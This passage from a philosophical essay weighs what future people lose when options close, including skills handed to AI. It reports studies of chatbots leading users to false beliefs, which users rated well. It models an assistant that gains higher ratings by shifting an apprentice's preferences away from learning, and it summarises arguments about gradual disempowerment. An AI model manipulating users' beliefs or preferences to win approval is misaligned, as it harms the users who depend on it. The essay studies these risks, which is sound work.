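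Westeren considers several principles for deciding how much to leave. Maximising total benefit, measured by what people would be willing to pay, does not discourage training later people to have preferences that are easy to satisfy. The philosopher David Wiggins proposed never risking what human life needs for the sake of luxuries, but people could follow that rule and still leave everyone in the position of the Man in the Pit. A more promising principle, adapted from John Rawls, is to make the worst-off generation as autonomous as possible. To see its drawback, suppose that a distant generation faces a catastrophe, and that people need a score of about 40 to live autonomous lives at all.

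| Policy | Present generation | Next generation | Generation facing catastrophe | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend freely | 90 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Save moderately | 70 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| Save everything possible | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

The last policy is best under the principle because its lowest score is the highest of the three. But under that policy nobody leads an autonomous life, and the unlucky generation gains very little. Westeren therefore adds a limit. Under the Trusteeship Principle, people should make the worst-off generation as autonomous as they can without reducing the present generation's autonomy too much. In the example, people who considered a fall to 10 excessive would save moderately.

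The obvious weakness is that the present generation, as trustee, decides what counts as an excessive sacrifice. Courts are wary of a similar conflict of interest when trustees set their own fees. Westeren would like all generations to deliberate together, but since they can't, he suggests institutions to represent the absent ones. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who advises the government and holds public bodies to their legal duties, and Westeren thinks such representatives almost certainly need more than advisory powers. Even a conscientious generation may misjudge what is excessive, because if it takes the comforts of its youth as normal, it will tend to see giving them up as too great a sacrifice.

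### What it is worth to wait

A town cannot use the Trusteeship Principle alone to decide whether to keep its last wood or its last tannery. To help with such choices, Westeren borrows the concept of option value from investment theory. Option value is the benefit of delaying an irreversible decision until more information is available. For example, suppose a student plans to pay for a philosophy degree, then hears that the government may cut philosophers' salaries next week. The student should wait a week if the deadline allows, even if the degree looks worthwhile today.

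Westeren treats letting something disappear as an investment of this kind. The benefits are the money and space it frees, and the risk is that the thing later turns out to be valuable. Suppose a factory on the site of the last wood would be worth 100. There is a one-in-five chance that, thirty years from now, clearing the wood will prove to have cost people 400, and otherwise it will have cost them nothing. Compared with keeping the wood for good, the expected gains are:

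- clearing it now: 100 − (0.2 × 400) = 20
- waiting, and clearing it only if it proves worthless: 0.8 × 100 = 80, less a cost of delay of, say, 10, which leaves 70.

Waiting is worth more than three times as much as clearing the wood now, because it avoids the one outcome in which clearing is a serious mistake. A planner who checks only whether clearing brings a net gain will still clear the wood, because the gain is 20.

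Adaptation could undermine this calculation. The figure of 400 measures how much better off people would be with the wood than without it. If they would adapt completely to its absence, and only satisfaction counts, that figure falls to zero. Clearing the wood now is then worth 100, and waiting is worth only 90. The argument from option value depends on someone being worse off without the wood, which the objection denies.

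One of Westeren's replies is that people do not always adapt. Under repressive governments, some go on valuing forbidden ways of life even when they suffer greatly for it. But dissidents usually know what the government has forbidden, and may hope to get it back. Westeren considers the point about hope, and answers that if complete adaptation made losses harmless, there might be nothing wrong with losing a vast number of valuable things, a conclusion Westeren calls absurd. A defender of the objection accepts that conclusion, so calling it absurd does not refute it. Westeren also replies that later people might discover that the wood had been objectively valuable. This reply works only if things can be valuable independently of what people want.

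A better reply is that people will continue to differ. Whatever options a society leaves them, some will prefer solitude and others crowds, and they will not all enjoy the same few activities. If so, a narrow set of options will suit some people and frustrate others, who will be worse off even by the standard of premise 2. Westeren thinks we can reasonably expect this without knowing what anyone will like. The reply casts doubt on premise 3, but its strength depends on how many people would fail to adapt and whether they would be frustrated in ways they could recognise. It does not apply to Zwarthoed's imaginary world, where everyone is satisfied by stipulation.

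If tastes will remain diverse, the things people preserve should be diverse as well. Westeren contrasts the Puszta, the great Hungarian grassland, with the South Downs, a range of low hills in England. One may inspire awe and the other may be beautiful, so keeping both serves people with different tastes better than keeping two sets of rolling hills. Later people may also care little for landscapes and a great deal for small plants or old customs, so no whole category should be lost. Since many people need to experience a thing directly to value it, examples should survive in different parts of the world. The last example of its kind deserves the most protection. The granddaughter's town might have to keep its wood if no other wood survived anywhere, but this argument gives the town only a weak reason to do so if the next county has a dozen like it.

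### What may a generation give up?

Keeping options open for future people places a burden on people living now. In *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, Doorn (2025) discusses a proposal to protect northern Europe from rising seas with two enormous dams, one between France and England and the other between Scotland and Norway. The dams would protect more than 25 million people, and the two scientists who proposed them estimate that doing nothing would cost 5 to 10 times as much as protecting the coast or retreating from it. But the dams would also turn the North Sea into a lake that would eventually become freshwater, irreversibly changing the sea and the lives of people who depend on it.

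Doorn argues that justice between generations requires preserving the resources that keep later people's choices open. This counts against the dams but also supports some form of coastal protection, because people can't choose to live in a city that is under water. Doorn responds by setting two limits. Living people can demand a minimum level of safety, but the risks they impose on later people to get it should not exceed a maximum. The trade-off remains between these limits, and Doorn notes elsewhere that some hard-to-reverse commitments are worse than others. Some options are even worth closing. Hormio's example is eradicating malaria, which would deprive later people of nothing they could use.

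A more basic objection is that new options can replace old ones. Economists have long debated whether enough machinery, knowledge and medicine can make up for lost natural resources. On a measure based on variety, the answer depends on what the new options allow people to do. A vaccine may give someone more healthy days to use all her capacities, so it might well make up for the loss of the warbler, especially if other birds remain, but it could not make up for the loss of everything she could feel affection for.

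This flexibility makes Raz's test easier to satisfy, but also makes it a weak defence against gradual loss. The test concerns human capacities, and people can exercise the same capacity in many ways. Suppose a region has forty trades and loses all but eight. If those eight, together with sport, music and family life, still occupy people's minds, bodies and feelings, then people there still have adequate options, even though they may have lost thirty-two ways of life. Westeren would ask for more, since diversity across a whole population requires a wider range than any one person needs, but also accepts that preserving things is often too expensive and that many potentially valuable things will be lost.

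Raz's test has one advantage over people's sense of what is normal. It refers to capacities that people of any period share, so a generation cannot meet it merely by lowering its expectations. But the test sets a minimum, and most places are well above it. The granddaughter has the river, the cinema, her work, and friends to argue with about how to run the town. Her town could lose its woods, its dialect and most of its trades, one after another, and still give its children enough options to shape their own lives.

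## What would count as a loss for people raised with AI?

Most adults who need to divide 8,432 by 31 use a calculator. Many once learned to do it on paper and have since forgotten how, and few of them mind. This kind of case supports the objection best, since even most people who reject the objection would agree that nothing important has been lost. Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* reminds worried teachers that writing did not ruin people's memories and calculators did not destroy mathematics.

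Research on older tools mostly supports this view. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of studies on AI and human thinking, notes that early findings of harm from generative AI conflict with pooled results from studies of school calculators and technology use in old age.

An example from surgery involves more judgement. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, recalls worrying when younger surgeons began to train in keyhole and robotic surgery that they would not know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many such complications without opening the abdomen.

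Three options are closed to the contented woman in a society that relies on AI, and doing routine tasks unaided looks the most like long division. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the similar example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS. They do not think she has less power over her life.

### Handing over many fields at once

If every skill people gave to machines were like long division, giving up twenty of them would amount to twenty harmless losses. The combined loss could be worse if the skills support one another.

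People who have forgotten long division can still check a calculator. If it says that 8,432 divided by 31 is 272, they can multiply 30 by 270 and see that the answer is about right. But checking a diagnosis takes much of the skill needed to make one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* distinguishes knowing what one wants from being able to tell whether an answer is good, both of which people call judgement. The review argues that relying on AI does not obviously threaten the first, but that the second fades without practice. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes how this could happen in a company. Junior staff who let AI draft and analyse everything never learn to recognise a bad answer, and nobody notices until a new kind of problem comes up.

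People who give up one skill also need something else to turn to. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" in a letter to a medical journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). A doctor who no longer has to search every frame of a video for growths can concentrate more on what to do about them. This works as long as there is a harder task that machines do less well. But the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila, quoted in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), says that generative AI is the first technology to automate thinking and interpretation across the board.

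Chehade's younger colleagues presumably also had older surgeons to call on while the new techniques improved. If doctors, engineers and lawyers all stop practising within the same few decades, there may be no experienced practitioners left to help.

### Do people keep a skill once AI does the work?

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible polyps (growths that sometimes turn into cancer) on the screen as the camera passes.

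The newest trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
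|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. They also seemed to have improved afterwards, but three of the seven did very few examinations in the last phase, and the gain disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

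This is reassuring, but the trial had so few doctors that it could have missed a real decline. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from about 28 percent to about 23 percent. The AI also did not help those doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues had reported a fall of about that size in Poland, in a study that shares an author, Yuichi Mori, with the Norwegian trial. They studied 19 doctors, each of whom had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found an adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent in the examinations they did without AI.

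Critics doubted that lost skill was the cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also thought three months was a very short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

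Another figure from the study supports these doubts. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations *with* AI, which is also below the original 28.4 percent (Healthcare in Europe, 2025). Lost skill might lower that rate too, but busier clinics or different patients would explain both falls more simply. Budzyń and colleagues replied to critics that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not settle it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), an October review, also treats the result as a signal that needs testing, though the nine main studies it appraises do not include the Norwegian trial.

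Randomised experiments give clearer results, but over much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked Americans to solve fraction problems, some with a chatbot and some without. They then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the larger of two fraction experiments, which analysed results from 585 people, those who had used the chatbot solved 71 percent of the final problems and the others solved 77 percent. The whole session took about 15 minutes.

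The drop was largest among people who had used the chatbot to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the problems, against 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on a test beforehand. Most of these people had learned fractions years before, and an effect that appears within minutes is more likely to reflect a change in effort, or less practice, than the decay of an old skill.

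Lenharo describes Rinta-Kahila's 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software for more than ten years. This is the longest period of use in any of these studies, though the software involved no AI. When the accountants lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their jobs.

All these people had the skill first. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, treats the loss of an existing skill as the most visible problem of its kind and, in principle, the easiest to fix, because earlier tests show what the person could once do and practice can restore it. According to *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, the medical student Simar Bajaj and the surgeon Joseph Sakran wrote in the *Guardian* that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may relearn it, but one who never learned may not be able to. The contented woman is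 like the doctor who never learned, and nobody has yet studied adults like her.

### Learning with AI

Studies of students come closer to showing how AI affects people raised with it. Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education for a review that Stanford released in November 2026. Only 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect, and 42 of those concerned tools for students.

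In studies, students tended to learn more when AI explained material to them than when it did their work, though neither use helped consistently. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the ideas in it. American college students wrote better essays with AI but lost that advantage when they next wrote one alone. But in some studies, students who used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI.

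One study in the review compared text problems in an online mathematics course, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and they did relatively worse on text problems in supervised exams. Nobody had told these students to use AI or assigned them to a group, so the result is better evidence of what students do when left to themselves.

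Several studies found that students liked working with AI more even when they learned no more. This matters for the objection because it means students can be more satisfied with a course without becoming more skilled. Those students still have teachers who could point this out, but in a society where the teachers also learned with AI, the teachers might not be able to.

Researchers who found lasting gains had usually checked for them only three days to a week later, and Walker and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether AI produces lasting gains. Most of the new studies also involved university students, who grew up before chatbots existed. These studies can show how AI affects people who already know how to study without it, but a child who has always had an assistant might learn less from struggling alone, or might learn to use the assistant better than any adult does now.

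### Do users notice, and do they approve?

Lenharo reports a 2026 survey in which 70 percent of American nurses and 77 percent of physicians said they feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. They know what they could lose because they already have those skills.

Sharma and colleagues studied people's conversations with AI instead of asking them how they use it. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025, looking for any that could lead a user to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not really her own, or act against her values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

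They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, and to conversations showing that they had actually come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that did not fit their values. Users often expressed regret in those conversations, as when someone sent a message Claude had written and then told Claude "it wasn't me".

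So people disapproved of harm only when they noticed it, and otherwise approved of it. The study is limited because few users rate their conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, its findings are a problem for anyone who treats approval as proof that people's preferences were satisfied. A man who asks a chatbot whether his neighbours are spying on him wants the truth. If it wrongly tells him that they are, he may be grateful even though he didn't get what he wanted.

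The contented woman's case is different because she has no false beliefs or unmet wishes. She also has no regrets, so this kind of study could not detect her loss, if she has one. Sharma and colleagues rely mainly on signs of regret to identify actions that go against a user's values.

### Losing influence without deciding to

People like her can end up unable to replace the systems they rely on without anyone deciding that they should. A hospital adopts a diagnostic system because it makes fewer mistakes. Insurers then charge more to hospitals without one, and medical schools drop the courses that students no longer need. Each step is reasonable, like each vote to clear an acre of Clark's forest.

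*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a much broader argument of this kind. It starts from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and create things. As AI becomes better and cheaper at these tasks, competition pushes organisations to use it instead. Institutions then depend less on people, so people have less power to correct institutions that go wrong. The paper argues that this could end in catastrophe without hostile AI or any single breakthrough.

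*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. AI has improved very quickly, so the link between work and influence may be the weaker part of the argument. Retired people do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But the state still depends on other people's labour, as every democracy so far has.

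There is also little sign so far of displacement large enough to support the argument. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, which found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours after two years. The systems in that study were much weaker than the ones people use now, and its results are little guide to the next two decades.

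A defender of the objection could accept the argument about influence but ask why losing it matters if people don't miss it and the systems keep treating them well. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the good treatment would last. Institutions that treat people well because they need them may not do so once they no longer need them. And on Pettit's account of freedom, people who depend on a system's continuing goodwill are already less free, however well it treats them.

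### When a system learns what people approve of

AI companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings. In the usual method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones people will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. If what people want changes as they use the chatbot, this method can reward the chatbot for changing their preferences.

Suppose an apprentice has ten sessions with an assistant and rates each out of 10. The assistant's total score is

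R₁(a₁) + R₂(a₂) + … + R₁₀(a₁₀),

where aₜ is the help it gives in session *t* and Rₜ is how she judges help at that point. The help she gets early on affects how she judges it later. On the first day she wants to learn her trade.

| The assistant's approach | Sessions 1–4 | Sessions 5–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes her work problems out | 5 each | 8 each | 68 |
| Gives her the answers | 8 each | 9 each | 86 |

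An assistant trained to get the highest total rating from the apprentice will give her the answers. By session 5 she no longer cares about learning the trade, and her ratings go up. If she had judged every session by what she wanted on the first day, she might have rated each one 3, for a total of 30. Nobody intended to make her want less, but her higher ratings count as success in training.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a general mathematical model of this problem, in which an AI system's actions can change a person's preferences. It shows that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. It also compares eight definitions of success for such a system and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

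A solution is hard to find. If we judged the assistant only by the apprentice's wishes on the first day, it could not talk her out of a bad idea or introduce her to something she would come to love. And a child who has used an assistant since she learned to talk, like the granddaughter in the case of the woods, has no earlier wishes to compare with her present ones.

Sharma and colleagues tested a standard model of human preferences on 360 invented conversations that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest made such takeovers neither much more nor much less common. This suggests a weaker pressure towards takeovers than the thumbs-up ratings alone would suggest. Companies also train their systems on written principles, not just on approval. But the result gives no reason to think that training on preferences will correct the problem.

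### Five tests for three closed options

The debates about adaptive preferences suggest several tests for whether a closed option is a loss. We can ask whether its absence frustrates the contented woman, and whether she would still approve of her life if she knew how her wants had formed. We can also ask whether the closure takes away one of Nussbaum's central capabilities, and whether it leaves her with the varied options that Raz requires. Since people forget what earlier generations had, we should also ask whether anyone could notice the closure and reverse it. The answers below assume that the AI systems work well.

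| Test | Doing routine tasks unaided | Earning a living by trained judgement | Helping to replace the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she feel frustrated? | No | Probably not, if she has an income and nobody else has such work | No, until the systems fail |
| Would she approve if informed? | Probably | Unclear, since she can't fully judge the work without training for it | Probably not, since she wants what the systems provide |
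| Does she lack a central capability? | No, as long as she can get help | Probably not, since she can seek work on the same terms as everyone else | Probably, if voters have no workable alternative to choose |
| Does she lack variety? | No | Only if nothing else uses her mind as fully | Hardly, since few people would ever have done this |
| Could people notice and reverse it? | Yes, with some months of practice | They would notice, but reversal needs teachers and people willing to pay | They might notice only in a crisis, and too late |

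The loss of the first option is minor by any of these tests, but it could become serious if the help stopped or if its provider began to use it against the person relying on it. A woman who can't work out whether she can afford a loan is vulnerable if the lender also supplies the assistant that advises her.

The second option is the hardest to classify. Unemployment today tends to cause lasting unhappiness, but in a society where nobody earns a living as a doctor, there may be no shame in being unable to. What a person raised there loses depends on what replaces the work. Amateurs still play chess seriously, decades after computers first beat the best players, and she might study medicine or bridge design just as seriously. But an amateur's diagnosis would affect nobody, and some people who had never been needed would miss it if they had once experienced it.

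The third option shows most clearly how the tests can give different results. She feels no loss, and her daily life is as varied as before, so by two of the tests she has lost nothing. But she wants good hospitals, so by her own standards she has reason to want a way to replace bad ones, unless we assume that the systems will never deteriorate.

### What AI gives in return

We have to weigh these losses against the options that AI opens, some of which are large. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez describes, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent. The trial did not measure deaths, but if earlier detection saves lives, some women will have years of options they would otherwise have lost.

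AI also lets people do things they never trained for. *Brainrot* (2026) is mostly about lost skills, but it cites a trial with almost 1,000 consultants in which those with AI did better at data-science tasks. The contented woman may be able to design her own house, run a business in a language she doesn't speak, or get legal advice that only the rich could once afford. If options are measured by their variety, she could easily have more than her grandparents did.

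Most of these options, though, depend on the systems. Her grandmother could take her skill as an engineer to another employer or another country, but the granddaughter can design a house only while the assistant is available on terms she can accept. Abilities that depend on the systems are still real, much as someone who can drive can travel even though she can't build a car. The more of these abilities she has, the more the third closed option matters, because she loses more if the systems fail and nobody can replace them.

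Keeping the second option open would also have a downside for other people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with older systems. When the AI was better than the person at a task, the two together did worse than the AI alone. In one trial, physicians with access to a chatbot scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74 percent. The chatbot alone scored 92 percent. If results like these hold in real clinics, a society that kept doctors in charge so that people could still have careers in medicine would be asking patients to accept more mistakes. It is hard to see why patients should agree to that for a career the contented woman doesn't want.

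The ability to replace the systems takes much less effort to keep, because only some people need it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that doctors regularly work with the AI switched off, in real examinations or in simulation, and that hospitals record separately how well doctors do with and without it. Bajaj and Sakran suggest something similar for trainees, and compare it to advice that pilots should sometimes fly without the autopilot. But the inexperienced doctors in Norway found a polyp in about eight more patients per hundred when they had AI, so a patient examined without it takes a risk for the benefit of people who may need a skilled doctor decades later. Simulation avoids that risk, though nobody yet knows how much simulated practice it takes to keep a profession able to work without AI.
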